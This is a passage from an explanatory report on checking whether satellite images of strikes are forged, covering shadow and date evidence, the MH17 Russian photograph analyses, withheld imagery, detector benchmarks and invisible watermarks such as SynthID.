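A major weakness of shadow checks is that a forger can defeat them by using a base image from the right season. Many imaging satellites pass over a place at about the same local time on every visit, so a base image from the previous June would have almost the same shadows as a genuine one from this June. The investigator also needs to know the building's height, and a slope can lengthen or shorten its shadow.

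The crater itself is harder to check. Its side casts a shadow only if it is steeper than the sun's elevation angle. A cone-shaped crater 30 metres wide and 6 metres deep has sides of about 22 degrees, so with the sun at 60 degrees, the side nearer the sun looks darker but casts no sharp shadow. A hard black shadow would be suspicious but not proof of editing, because real craters have uneven walls.

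### Evidence from the claimed date

A careful edit of a genuine view could pass every check so far. A picture that fails them is false, but a bomb may still have fallen, as drones really had hit the base in Bahrain. When the location is genuine, only evidence from around 14 June can show what happened there. Each source can confirm something different about the crater:

| Source | Width of one pixel | Size of the crater | What it could confirm |
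|---|---|---|---|
| Another commercial image | 0.3 m | 100 × 100 pixels | The crater, its shape, and damage to the hospital |
| Planet's near-daily images | about 3 m | 10 × 10 pixels | A new round mark in the right place |
| Sentinel-2 | 10 m | 3 × 3 pixels | A change in the ground between two dates |
| Sentinel-1 radar | about 10 m | 3 × 3 pixels | A possible change, even under cloud |
| NASA FIRMS heat detections | 375 m at best | about 0.5% of a pixel | A fire somewhere nearby |

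A second sharp image is the best evidence. If another company's satellite photographed an unbroken lawn beside the hospital on 15 June, the claim is false. If it photographed the crater, the claim is probably true, but the investigator would still want an image from shortly before 14 June to show that the crater is new.

Sentinel-2 images provide weaker evidence and are more useful for disproving a large crater than for confirming one. Depending on how the pixel grid falls, only one to four pixels lie entirely inside the crater, and the pixels at its edge also cover lawn. Pale soil thrown over dark grass should still stand out, so an unchanged lawn in a clear image from 16 June would count heavily against the claim. On bare, sandy ground, the crater might not show at all. If the pixels did change, the cause could equally be a builder's trench or a burnt patch.

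Radar pulses pass through cloud, and broken ground reflects them differently from smooth paving, so a crater in a car park may change the echo. But radar images are naturally grainy, so a change of nine pixels could easily be noise. Radar is more useful for larger changes, such as a flood or a row of collapsed buildings.

FIRMS, NASA's fire information system, maps places where satellites have detected unusual heat, usually within about three hours. A crater isn't hot, so it would not appear. A fire started by the bomb might appear, even if it was much smaller than a pixel, but the detection couldn't show whether the hospital or the petrol station across the road was burning. Satellites may also miss a fire that burns out between two passes. Heat data would, however, be a very good check for the false Gulf oil fires, because large oil fires burn for a long time and give off a lot of heat.

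Evidence from the ground can supply the detail that these satellites lack. If the image is real, a resident's video should show the crater at the right distance from the same wing of the hospital, and staff or local reporters should know about an explosion that large. The investigator has to make sure that these accounts don't all come from the original post, because ten news sites that repeat one caption count as one source. A lack of reports is hard to interpret when the fighting has cut off phones and driven reporters away.

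### Russia's photographs of Ukrainian missile launchers

The investigation into Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 shows how investigators check suspect images published by a government. A Buk surface-to-air missile destroyed the aircraft over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing all 298 people on board. On 21 July, the Russian defence ministry presented six satellite photographs as evidence about Ukrainian air defences.

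Two of the photographs showed a Ukrainian base near Donetsk, with a Buk launcher present on 14 July and missing on 17 July. A third showed two launchers in a field near the village of Zaroshchenske on 17 July, and a fourth showed the field empty a day later. The ministry suggested that Ukraine had moved its launchers into position and shot down the airliner. The places were real, so the dispute was about the dates and the vehicles.

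Bellingcat's *Forensic Analysis of Satellite Images Released by the Russian Ministry of Defense* (2015) began with the files on the ministry's own website, to rule out changes by anyone else. Metadata in two files showed that someone had saved them with Photoshop. That proves very little, because the ministry had to use some program to add its labels.

Comparing the photographs with dated Google Earth images gave much stronger evidence. A parked vehicle at the base was leaking a liquid, presumably oil. Google Earth's image from 30 May showed no pool beside it. The Russian photograph labelled 14 July showed a pool, the one labelled 17 July showed a larger pool, and Google Earth's image from 19 June showed a larger one still. Both Russian photographs therefore seemed to come from between 30 May and 19 June, about a month before their labelled dates. Changes in the plants and soil around the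 base supported this order.

Bellingcat had less evidence at Zaroshchenske. It concluded from marks in the soil that the ministry's photograph of the two launchers was taken before 15 July, but it could not narrow the date as it had for the base.

Readers then donated money for an image from the day of the crash. Bellingcat's *Comparison of Digital Globe 17 July Satellite Imagery* (2015) used a commercial satellite picture of the base taken at 11:08 local time on 17 July. The Russian photograph was marked 11:32, with no time zone. That would be 24 minutes after the commercial image if it meant Kyiv time, or 36 minutes before it if it meant Moscow time.

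The commercial image showed the "missing" launcher still in its place. Someone could in theory have driven it away and back in that half hour, though Bellingcat found photographs of the same launcher looking damaged and rusty. The landscape is stronger evidence. The Russian photographs showed vegetation that was gone by 2 July and could not have grown back in half an hour. They also showed worn patches of grass that matched an image from 30 May, and a field without the plough marks that were visible on 17 July.

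### The dispute over error level analysis

Bellingcat's first report also claimed that the photographs had been altered, based largely on error level analysis. This method relies on the fact that JPEG files lose detail when they are saved. The analyst saves the picture again at a known quality and measures how much each part changes. Parts that have already been saved several times tend to change less, so a pasted object may stand out from its surroundings.

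In the photograph of the base, the clouds had different error levels from the ground between them. Bellingcat thought someone had probably added the clouds to cover details that would reveal the real date. In the Zaroshchenske photograph, squares around the vehicles had different error levels from the field.

But error levels also depend on what is in the picture. Sharp edges change more than smooth areas, so a cloud and a ploughed field may differ even in an untouched photograph. Bellingcat tried to allow for this by testing a Google Earth image of a similar cloud, and found no large difference. However, this was a single comparison, and the Google Earth image had been processed differently.

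Jens Kriese, a German specialist in image forensics, told Der Spiegel that the approach was not very robust. Neal Krawetz, who ran the website Bellingcat had used for the analysis, also disagreed with its conclusions, according to *Betreiber von distanziert sich von Bellingcats Analyse* (2015), a German post on a blog hostile to Bellingcat. The critics had good reason to object to how confidently Bellingcat described the alterations. But their objection did not affect the dates, which Bellingcat based on details anyone could compare by eye, such as the pool of oil and the missing bushes.

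### What later investigators found

The satellite tracker Marco Langbroek (2016) checked the viewing angle of the Zaroshchenske photograph. He found that Resurs-P1, a Russian satellite with a resolution of one metre, had passed at the labelled time and could have photographed the field. The satellite rose no higher than 57.5 degrees above the horizon, so a photograph from it should have shown part of the launchers' sides. But the picture seemed to have been taken from almost directly overhead. A simple computer model of a launcher, viewed from the satellite's angle, did not match the picture.

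The shadows also looked wrong to Langbroek, who thought they should have pointed slightly farther left. He warned, however, that he was not a photo interpreter and that the vehicles were only a few pixels wide. With the sun 60.6 degrees above the horizon, a Buk about 3.8 metres tall should have cast a shadow 3.8 ÷ tan 60.6° = 2.1 metres long, which is only about two pixels at a resolution of one metre. The shadow evidence is therefore weak, and the viewing-angle evidence is only somewhat better.

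Langbroek took the criticism of Bellingcat's error level analysis seriously but agreed with Bellingcat's dating of a Russian base photograph labelled 14 July. By 2 July, one parked vehicle had shifted slightly and another had filled an empty space. The photograph showed neither change, which suggests it was taken before 2 July.

Arms control researchers Dill, Lewis and colleagues (2016) repeated the search for alterations with Tungstène, a professional forensic program that compares compression and noise across a picture and looks for copied pixels. They concluded that someone had almost certainly altered or added the cloud on the left of the base photograph. The launchers at Zaroshchenske also looked more like the added labels than like the field. Edits ranging from sharpening to pasting could explain this.

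This analysis used better tools and supports Bellingcat's suspicion, but it doesn't show exactly what happened to the picture. The Russian ministry said it had blurred the field to hide the satellite's resolution, and blurring the ground could make the vehicles stand out. Dill and colleagues had only poor-quality slides and called on Russia to release the originals.

Dutch prosecutors had been asking for the same files since October 2015. The Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Alternative scenarios* (2020) describes what they learned from other sources. The European Space Agency supplied a satellite image from 17 July that showed the launcher at the base. Investigators found it in the same spot in several images between 30 May and 3 September, with its upper part always turned at the same 45-degree angle. The prosecutors also found that Ukrainian forces had abandoned the base in early July.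 Bellingcat had described Ukrainian soldiers there as late as 16 July, but this disagreement doesn't affect the dating of the photographs.

A Google Earth image of Zaroshchenske from 16 July showed ploughing or some other disturbance in a field that looked untouched in the Russian photograph labelled 17 July. The Dutch meteorological institute also found heavy cloud over the area on 18 July, so the clear Russian photograph of an empty field could not have been taken that day.

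Russia answered in March 2020, a week before the trial opened. It said it had not kept the Zaroshchenske images because cloud had covered up to 90% of the first and more than 90% of the second. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the clear photographs the ministry had shown in 2014.

The Hague District Court ruled in November 2022 that the missile came from a different field, near Pervomaiskyi, and satellite images helped confirm this location. According to the court's *Transcript of the MH17 judgment hearing* (2022), images from 20 and 21 July showed a dark patch and vehicle tracks more than three metres wide that were absent on 16 July. Those changes alone could have had another cause. But a journalist had filmed traces of fire in the field, and a witness, intercepted calls, phone mast data and photographs of a smoke trail all indicated the same area.

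The court thought it inconceivable that anyone could have fabricated so many kinds of evidence so quickly and consistently. The same reasoning applies to the hospital. A forger can use AI to add a crater to one picture in seconds, but would also need a matching video from the street, a change in the Sentinel-2 data and witnesses who agree.

### Cloud, missed days and old pictures

Even a murder investigation with government help could not get a satellite image of the real launch site from the day of the crash. The Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Investigation of satellite data* explains that satellites save energy by recording images only 10% to 30% of the time. Many also follow similar orbits, so they photograph the same places at about the same hour and leave others uncovered. A commercial dealer found images of the launch site from 16, 20 and 21 July but none from 17 July, and cloud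 had spoiled the images from 18 and 19 July. China told the investigators that its satellite had not been working.

The same problem could arise with the hospital. Sentinel-2 passes over every five days. If each pass has an even chance of cloud, there is a one in four chance that two in a row will show nothing, leaving the investigator still waiting ten days after the alleged strike. Bad weather may last even longer. By then, workers may have filled in a real crater, or a false image may have reached most of the people who will ever see it.

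Money is less of an obstacle than it was in 2015, but the sharpest images can still cost thousands of dollars. The image investigators need may also not exist. For example, a company's archive may have no image of a small town between the last routine satellite pass and the day the town enters the news.

Free maps are often too old to help with the last step. NPR notes that Google Earth isn't always current but is useful as a reference for newer images from other satellites. In the hospital case, a Google Earth image from October could reveal the base image and expose the edit, but it could not show whether a bomb fell in June.

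### When suppliers withhold images

The public may not see a satellite image even if it was taken in perfect weather. During the war with Iran, Planet had extended its delay on images of the Middle East to two weeks by 10 March 2026. The company said this was meant to keep adversaries from using the images to attack the United States and its allies, according to Ynet's *Planet Labs halts Iran war imagery indefinitely* (2026).

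On 4 April, Planet told customers that it would indefinitely withhold images of Iran and the surrounding conflict region (Shakil, 2026, for Reuters). The US government had asked all satellite image providers to do this, though the measure was voluntary, according to the email quoted by The Free Press Journal. The restriction covered images taken from 9 March onward, and Planet expected it to last until the end of the war (The American Bazaar, 2026).

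The Jerusalem Post reports that Planet would still release some images case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest. A newsroom checking the hospital crater might well qualify. But it would have to wait for an answer and would see only what the company chose to release, which makes it hard to survey a whole region for unreported damage.

Vantor, by contrast, told Reuters that the government had not contacted it, and told Space.com that its controls over parts of the Middle East did not follow "a specific U.S. government request", according to Gohd (2026), in *'It probably will start a precedent'*. Images withheld under a company's own policy are still unavailable to fact-checkers.

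SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported on 5 July that Planet had quietly rolled back its restrictions on Middle East images. It is unclear whether the rollback was complete, because other reports mention only some restored access. The EU's delay on Sentinel data over the Gulf hinders this kind of check less, because it lasts only 24 hours.

The United States has limited access to satellite images before. Kruczek (2026), in *When Washington Closes the Shutter*, recounts that the government bought up images of Afghanistan from Ikonos, an early commercial satellite. A separate US rule barred American companies from selling images of Israel sharper than 2 metres per pixel, a limit that later changed to 0.4 metres. A 30-metre crater covers 15 by 15 pixels at 2 metres per pixel, enough to see it but not to examine its rim, and 75 by 75 pixels at 0.4 metres.

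These restrictions can have a serious military purpose, since an image of damage to an air base also shows an enemy what its attack missed. But a forger can still use old pictures of the base.

### If the reference map is itself altered

This procedure assumes that the reference images are genuine, but some have been altered. The Federation of American Scientists has documented that Google blurred military sites and prisons in France and Belgium. It also reports that Israel has hidden military facilities on its official map under fake farms, deserts or daubs of paint. In 2026, the Norwegian broadcaster NRK reported that the Russian company Yandex had begun to blur sites in Russia.

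A realistic alteration is more dangerous than a blur because it can reverse the result of a check. Suppose a strike leaves a crater beside a hospital, and a government persuades a map company to show an intact lawn there in an image dated after the strike. An investigator who trusts the map would then conclude that a genuine photograph of the crater is fake.

The investigator can guard against this by comparing several suppliers. The Federation of American Scientists says it is fairly easy to find an uncensored image of a blurred site on another platform, particularly one in a different legal jurisdiction. Sentinel-2 can also expose a large alteration on a sharper map, since its nine pixels would show disturbed ground where the map showed grass. They would not reveal a single erased truck, so the investigator needs a second supplier with images about as sharp as the first to detect smaller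 changes.

Two maps are not independent if they use the same picture. In June 2016, Google Earth published a satellite photograph of the town of Makiivka, reportedly taken as the Buk that shot down MH17 was passing through. The Dutch Public Prosecution Service had already bought the same photograph through a dealer. A match between such copies is evidence that Google did not alter the picture, but a second observation of the town would have to come from another satellite.

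An investigator who saved a dated view of the hospital before the dispute can also show that the map has changed since. Someone who wanted to hide a long-standing building would have to alter every earlier image in the archive as well, and could not change the copies that other people had downloaded.

Comparing images from several suppliers offers less protection if one government can influence all of them, as the American request to every provider in April 2026 showed. It is harder for any single government to control images from European, American and Chinese satellites. Each supplier may still have reasons to hide something, but an American and a Chinese company are unlikely to remove the same crater from their images.

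## How well do automated detectors find an edit in a satellite image?

Detectors are programs that learn from labelled examples to tell altered pictures from genuine ones. They need only the suspect picture and take a few seconds, while an investigator may wait days for a second satellite image of the same place. They do very well on fakes that resemble their training examples, but much worse on fakes made with other tools. They also raise too many false alarms to pick out a few fakes in a large collection.

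### Two tasks and three kinds of clue

Some detectors score the whole image for how likely it is to be fake. Others attempt localisation, which means finding the altered pixels. A whole-image detector can easily miss a small edit. The 100-pixel-wide crater beside the hospital fills about 1% of a 1024 by 1024 pixel image. The detectors in *Deepfake Geography* shrink every image to 224 by 224 pixels, which would leave the crater about 22 pixels wide.

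Detectors look for several kinds of clue, including the picture's frequency pattern. A mathematical operation called the Fourier transform separates a picture into patterns of light and dark that repeat at different spacings, from the broad shading of a field to the fine grain of a roof. Many generators build a picture by enlarging a small grid of numbers, which can distort the finest patterns. In *SFNet*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a detector that filters out the coarse patterns, examines the fine ones and combines the result with ordinary visual features. They warn that different generators distort the fine patterns in different ways.

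Noise can also help reveal an edit. A sensor leaves faint grain in an image, and compression leaves its own marks. Software can remove most of the visible scene to isolate this noise residue, which may differ between a pasted aircraft and the runway around it. TruFor, a widely used program for locating edits, compares the residue across a picture and also uses the picture's visible content.

Newer detectors use large vision models, which convert pictures into lists of numbers. One of these models, DINOv3, was trained on about 1.7 billion web images. Researchers can leave such a model unchanged and train only a small classifier on the numbers it produces. *Frozen DINO Localizes Image Edits Without a Localizer* (2026) describes a method that doesn't need the classifier. It runs a DINO model on a picture and on a slightly disturbed copy, then locates the edit from how much the numbers for each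 patch change.

### High scores on familiar fakes

According to the University of Washington, the 2021 Tacoma study tested whether its own fakes could be detected from their frequency patterns, spatial features and colour histograms, which count how often each colour occurs. The method scored 94%, but every fake showed the same city and came from one kind of generator.

Later researchers used far more images. RSFAKE-1M, a dataset from 2025, has 500,000 genuine overhead images and 500,000 fakes made with diffusion models. The same year, *Deepfake Geography* compared two types of neural network on more than 130,000 images. A convolutional network, which analyses small neighbouring areas and combines the results, was 87.02% accurate. A vision transformer, which can directly compare distant parts of a picture, was 95.11% accurate. Comparing distant parts should help it detect a copied patch of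 forest or a river with an impossible bend. The convolutional network also classified some genuine deserts and cloudy stretches of ocean as fake, apparently because they had so little structure.

These results are weak evidence of how well detectors find today's fakes, because the comparison used images from two older generators, StyleGAN2 and CycleGAN, for both training and testing. Arndt and colleagues trained five detectors on one dataset at a time, then tested them on others. They averaged each detector's accuracy on real images with its accuracy on fakes, so guessing would score 0.5. After training on the Tacoma study's images, a detector called AIDE scored 1.00 on other images from that study but 0.48 on Oak Ridge's new dataset. After training on RSFAKE-1M, it scored 0.98 on that dataset and 0.68 on Oak Ridge's.

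The detectors may have learned flaws specific to each dataset. *Towards a satellite image manipulation and deepfake localization benchmark dataset* reports blurring, warped features and website logos among the older fakes. A detector can get a high score by recognising these flaws, but a careful forger would avoid them.

### The Oak Ridge test

Oak Ridge released the Geospatial Deepfakes Dataset (GDD) in November 2026. It contains 18,410 images, of which 8,500 are genuine, 7,500 are wholly synthetic and 2,410 have a particular region altered. It is only about 2% the size of RSFAKE-1M, but its images come from six collections of real imagery and eight generators. This variety seems to help, since detectors trained on GDD averaged 0.71 on the other datasets, compared with 0.63 for those trained on RSFAKE-1M.

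Arndt and colleagues trained the five detectors on GDD and tested them in three ways. The in-domain test used new images from the same sources and generators as the training set. The cross-generator test used fakes from three generators not used in training. The cross-domain test used those same fakes, but with genuine images from three new collections. The table shows the share of images that each detector classified correctly.

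| Detector | In-domain | Cross-generator | Cross-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| DINOv3 with a simple classifier | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Co-SPY | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| SimLBR | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| UnivFD | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.70 |

AIDE, which combines frequency clues with features from a vision model, misclassified 1% of the familiar images and 19% of the unfamiliar ones. The result on unfamiliar images better indicates how it would perform in real investigations, because an investigator rarely knows which tool a forger used and may receive genuine images from any satellite.

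Even 0.81 probably overstates how well detectors find AI edits of real places. In the cross-domain test, AIDE detected 323 of 333 fakes from Stable Diffusion 3.5, some of which had obvious faults. It detected only 173 of 333 from RSPaint, and the DINOv3 detector found 101. RSPaint works from a real overhead image, so its fakes are the closest to an edit such as an added crater.

AIDE can do much better when it has been trained on images from the same model. It detected 148 of 150 images from NeDS, a disaster simulator whose images were in its training set. Developers could therefore improve a detector by training it on fakes from each new editor, but it would remain weak against that editor's images until they did.

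### Why genuine images raise false alarms

The detectors also made mistakes on genuine images from new sources. AIDE wrongly flagged 10% of the images from one collection of aerial photographs but 30% of those from OrbitalNet, a collection of satellite images. Co-SPY flagged 82% of the OrbitalNet images. The hardest of these to classify included cloudy scenes, landscapes without buildings or trees, and images with low contrast. In another collection, some of the hardest were greyscale, as many genuine satellite images are.

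Ordinary map processing can leave the same traces as tampering. Qi and colleagues note that orthorectified images often have local distortions and that distant views are naturally blurred and noisy. Orthorectification interpolates new pixel values, as an editing program does when someone resizes a pasted object. Noise and colours change at the seams of a mosaic as they would at the edge of a splice. Sharpening exaggerates fine patterns. Repeated JPEG compression can weaken the evidence of a real edit or leave different marks in images that are later joined into one map.

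A harmless adjustment can change a detector's results. When Arndt and colleagues increased the contrast of the 333 OrbitalNet images, false alarms fell from 100 to 81 for AIDE and from 87 to 63 for SimLBR, but rose from 40 to 44 for the DINOv3 detector. The adjustment doesn't change the place shown, so an investigator should be wary of a result that depends on the contrast.

### How many alarms would be right?

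The value of an alarm depends on how common fakes are. Suppose a newsroom has 1,000 satellite images, of which 10 are fake. In the cross-domain test, AIDE correctly judged 82% of the real images and 79% of the fakes. At those rates it would find about 8 of the 10 fakes, but it would also wrongly flag 18% of the 990 genuine images, or about 178. The share of alarms that are right would be

7.9 ÷ (7.9 + 178.2) ≈ 4%

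The 79% comes from wholly synthetic images, not local edits. If the 10 fakes were as hard to spot as those from RSPaint, AIDE would find about 5 of them, and under 3% of its alarms would be right. The DINOv3 detector correctly accepted 93% of genuine images, more than AIDE did. If it caught fakes at its overall rate, about 9% of its alarms would be right.

An alarm is more likely to be right when an investigator already has good reason to suspect the image. If half of the images were fake, about 81% of AIDE's alarms would be right. AIDE could also save work on the collection of 1,000, because checking only the 186 flagged images by hand would probably uncover 8 of the 10 fakes. But a newsroom shouldn't publish the flagged images as fakes. The Washington Post verified 109 satellite images from Iranian media, and a detector with AIDE's false-alarm rate would have wrongly flagged about 20 of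 them.

### Scoring a map of the altered pixels

A localisation program marks the pixels it considers altered, and researchers compare these with the correct region. Simple accuracy would be misleading, since a program that marked nothing would still be right about 99% of the pixels in the hospital picture. Researchers therefore use the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of marked pixels that really are altered, with recall, the share of altered pixels that the program marked:

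F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the program marks 12,000 pixels, and 8,000 of them are among the crater's 10,000. Precision is 67%, recall is 80%, and F1 is about 0.73, compared with 1 for a perfect map.

Arndt and colleagues trained TruFor on FLDCF, an older set of altered overhead images. It scored 0.951 on that set but only 0.266 on GDD, worse than the 0.620 scored by the standard version, which was trained on neither set. FLDCF's AI fakes fill randomly chosen areas with a reconstruction of what was there before, which is very different from adding an aircraft. When the researchers trained TruFor on GDD instead, it scored 0.795 there.

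The scores varied greatly with the type of edit:

| Type of edit in GDD | Standard TruFor | TruFor trained on GDD |
|---|---|---|
| Object copied within an image | 0.438 | 0.641 |
| Full regeneration | 0.354 | 0.747 |
| Random square copied within an image | 0.731 | 0.802 |
| Object pasted from another image | 0.689 | 0.824 |
| Random square pasted from another image | 0.823 | 0.867 |
| AI-made content pasted into the original | 0.684 | 0.890 |

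Copied objects remained the hardest to locate, probably because they have the same noise, colours and level of detail as their surroundings. The researchers also blurred the edges of the copied objects but not of the random squares. A person may spot copies better than a program, at least when a forger repeats something conspicuous, as with the matching smoke plumes at Ras Laffan.

The 0.890 for AI-made content is weak evidence that TruFor can locate edits made by other generators. RSPaint made all of GDD's inpainted edits, in both the training and test images, so TruFor may have learned to recognise RSPaint specifically. GDD has no localisation test with an unseen inpainting model. In tests on ordinary photographs, Mareen and colleagues found that programs trained to locate one generator's edits usually did badly on another's.

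### What is the altered region in a regenerated picture?

The altered region of a splice is the pasted part, but in a fully regenerated picture every pixel is new, even though only the crater is false. GDD counts only the requested change as altered. A program that marked the whole hospital picture would therefore find every pixel of the crater, but with a precision of only 1%, so its F1 would be about 0.02. It would score this low even though the satellite had recorded none of the pixels it marked.

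An investigator may want to know which pixels are synthetic or which things on the ground are false. In a regenerated image, noise clues can at best show which pixels are synthetic. To find a false crater, a detector has to pick up something odd about the crater itself.

Mareen and colleagues found that edits are harder to detect in regenerated pictures than in spliced photographs. TruFor's average F1 fell from 0.75 on splices in ordinary photographs to 0.14 on regenerated pictures, and CAT-Net's fell from 0.89 to 0.02. Training on regenerated pictures raised the score of a third program, MMFusion, from 0.13 to 0.74.

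This kind of training can also teach a program to detect prominent objects instead of signs of editing. In one example, TruFor located a regenerated tennis racket in one version of a photograph but missed a changed background sign in another. Its training had included only edits to recognisable objects, and adding edits in random places to the training reduced the problem. A similar bias in satellite images could lead a program to flag a genuine aircraft and miss a trench erased from a field.

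### Current commercial editors

There appear to be no published tests of detectors on satellite images edited with current commercial tools such as Nano Banana 2 or gpt-image-2. The closest evidence comes from ordinary photographs.

In *Seeing the Edit*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on 1,950 photographs edited with Google's original Nano-Banana and 1,950 genuine ones. They measured AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen edited picture a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and perfect ranking gives 100%. None of the existing detectors they tried exceeded 58%.

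After training on Nano-Banana's edits, TruFor reached 99%. The researchers also collected two edits of each of another 390 photographs, one made with Nano-Banana and one with Qwen-Image-Edit. The retrained TruFor scored 94% on the Nano-Banana versions but 41% on the Qwen versions, which is worse than guessing.

To find out what TruFor had learned to detect, the researchers made two new versions of each of 630 edited photographs. In one, they restored the original pixels in the edited region and kept Nano-Banana's pixels everywhere else. In the other, they put only the edited region into the original photograph. TruFor distinguished the versions without the edit from the originals with an AUC of 82%, compared with 72% for the versions with the edit. It was mostly detecting a trace that Nano-Banana leaves across the whole picture, which might come from regeneration, from Google's invisible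 watermark or from both.

Such a detector would probably also flag a genuine satellite image that someone had only asked Nano-Banana to sharpen. The flag would be correct, because AI had processed the image, but a reader might wrongly conclude that the damage it shows is fake.

A forger can remove most of the trace that AI editing leaves across the whole picture by pasting the edited region back into the original. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) reports a test in which this trick reduced the accuracy of Sightengine, a commercial detection service, to about 55%. But the paste creates a splice, which localisation programs are better at finding. Investigators should therefore try both kinds of detector, since each can catch fakes that the other misses.

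Localisation programs also have trouble with unfamiliar commercial editors. In *PromptForge-350k*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a program to locate changes made by four editors that follow written instructions. Its F1 on Nano-Banana's edits was 0.66 when the training set included that editor and 0.31 when it didn't. For FLUX.1 Kontext, an editor that anyone can download, the scores were 0.84 and 0.68. Random guessing would score about 0.15, so the program did better than chance on Nano-Banana's edits even without training on them, but not well enough to show an investigator reliably which building had been edited.

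### Screenshots and reposted pictures

Moderate compression and cropping don't always make a detector much worse. When Wang and colleagues compressed their test pictures as JPEGs at quality 80 and cropped them by 20%, the average F1 fell only from 0.752 to 0.746. Their training data included compressed and cropped pictures, which probably helped.

Harsher treatment has a much larger effect. For *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), researchers sent 20,000 real and AI-generated images through services such as WhatsApp, Telegram and X two to six times, and also copied them by methods such as photographing them on a screen. *Simplicity Prevails* (2026) reports that two specialised detectors, SAFE and NPR, then recognised fewer than 1% of the fakes. A simple classifier built on a large vision model, MetaCLIP2, was still about 72% accurate. The classifier probably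 relies less on the fine patterns that compression and rephotographing destroy.

A screenshot alters an image less than a photograph of the screen does, because it involves no lens and adds no sensor noise. But it may resize the picture, and posting it usually adds compression. A forger could do more damage to the traces of an edit with an AI upscaler, which invents fine detail as it enlarges a picture. Mareen and colleagues found that AI upscaling substantially weakened the traces that both whole-image detectors and localisation programs use.

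*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a more realistic test, using 600 AI-made or AI-edited images that had circulated online, including screenshots, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. The detector AIDE found 21% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 12% of the genuine photographs. Of 126 fakes that appeared inside posts or collages, it found 12% in the full screenshots and 35% after the researchers cropped away the surroundings. It therefore helps to crop a screenshot to the picture itself before using a detector of this kind.

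General AI models that can answer questions about images did better. Gemini 3.8 Flash found 60% of the fakes and wrongly flagged under 2% of the genuine photographs. At those rates, a collection of 1,000 images with 10 fakes would produce about 6 correct alarms and 16 false ones. That means 28% of the alarms would be correct, compared with 4% for AIDE in the satellite test.

Some of this advantage came from clues outside the picture. On the 126 posts and collages, cropping lowered Gemini's success rate from 78% to 60%, because it often removed a caption or an AI company's visible mark. These models can also use information from the news, and their training data may have included some of the fakes. Neither advantage would apply to a new picture of a crater at a little-known hospital.

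Most of the systems tested missed small edits. Yu and colleagues had the original photographs for 20 edited images. In 17 of these pairs, most of the 24 systems accepted both pictures as real. In one pair, someone had removed two parked vehicles from a photograph and submitted it as proof that a fire hazard was gone. No system judged both pictures in that pair correctly. Removing two vehicles from a satellite image of a military yard would be a similar edit, but it would change far fewer pixels.

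## Do invisible watermarks survive screenshots, cropping and pasting?

An invisible watermark is a trace that an image editor's maker adds on purpose, unlike the accidental traces that detectors look for. It changes the pixels too slightly for anyone to see, but a matching program can read it later. A watermark that covers a whole picture usually survives compression, a screenshot or an ordinary crop. The watermark is much harder to read after someone pastes a small marked patch, such as a crater, into an unmarked satellite image.

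Checks for Google's watermark, SynthID, have also given wrong or contradictory answers. In some cases the error came from the chatbot that reported the result, not from the watermark. In others, nobody outside Google can tell whether the watermark or the chatbot failed.

### How the mark gets into a picture

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's watermarking system, which uses two neural networks. An encoder slightly adjusts the pixels of a picture after an image model has finished it. A decoder can then give any picture a score, which is higher the more clearly the picture contains such adjustments. Because the watermark is added after the picture is generated, Google can mark the output of all its image models in the same way, whereas some other watermarks are part of the generation process and work with only one model.

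Google trains the encoder and decoder to make this sum as small as possible, on average:

*ℓ*(*g*(*τ*(*f*(*x*))), +1) + *ℓ*(*g*(*τ*(*x*)), −1)

Here *x* is a picture, *f* is the encoder and *g* is the decoder, which should return +1 for a marked picture and −1 for an unmarked one. *τ* is random handling, such as compression or rotation, and *ℓ* is the penalty for a wrong answer. The first term penalises missed marks and the second false alarms. The condition *d*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) ≤ *ε* limits the visible difference between the original and marked pictures to at most *ε*.

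An early watermarking method hid information in the least significant digits of the pixel values, where ordinary handling easily destroyed it. Training a watermarking system on randomly damaged pictures favours patterns that last longer.

The mark can also carry a message, called a payload. SynthID-O, the version that Google offers to partner companies, fits 136 bits into a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, which is enough to record which company or model made the picture. In principle, the payload could also point to a stored record of the map view and request used to make a Google Earth picture.

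The message is more fragile than the mark, so a checker may be able to tell that a picture has a mark without being able to read the whole message. After random handling, the decoder read 99.59% of the bits correctly. If errors were independent, it would read all 136 bits correctly in only about 57% of pictures (0.9959¹³⁶). The true share is likely to be higher because errors probably cluster in the most damaged pictures, and spare bits can help correct mistakes.

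### Visibility, robustness and false alarms

A stronger mark is easier to read but also more visible, and a longer message makes it harder to keep the mark both readable and invisible. To test visibility, the SynthID team tried to pick out the marked version of a picture shown beside the unmarked one. They aimed for a success rate between 40% and 60%, which is close to chance. They also asked outside raters to look for flaws in single pictures, because most people never see the unmarked version. SynthID-O added fewer visible flaws than any other system they tested.

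Gowal and colleagues mention that pictures are harder to watermark when they are black-and-white, have low contrast or contain few colours. In these, the mark may be visible or easy to damage. Many overhead images fit this description, including greyscale satellite images and views of desert or open sea. A watermarking system can also leave nearly uniform pictures unmarked, so a ship added to a calm sea might be a harder case than a crater added to a town.

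The decoder gives each picture a score, and a picture counts as watermarked if its score passes a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more damaged watermarks but also flags more unmarked pictures. Gowal and colleagues set theirs so that about 0.1% of unmarked pictures would be flagged. The system can also return no verdict when the score is unclear.

At that rate, an alarm from a watermark reader is much stronger evidence than one from a detector that looks for accidental traces. Suppose a newsroom has 1,000 satellite images, of which 10 are fakes that carry the mark. The watermark reader would find nearly all 10 and wrongly flag about one of the 990 genuine images, so about 91% of its alarms would be right. For AIDE, one of the better detectors in the Oak Ridge test, the figure was about 4%. But if only five of the 10 fakes came from a tool that adds the mark, the watermark reader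 would miss the other five.

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O and several other systems on 10,000 ordinary photographs. They altered the images in 30 ways, first at random strengths and then at the harshest strength they considered reasonable. The table shows how often each system detected its own watermark, with the threshold set for a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

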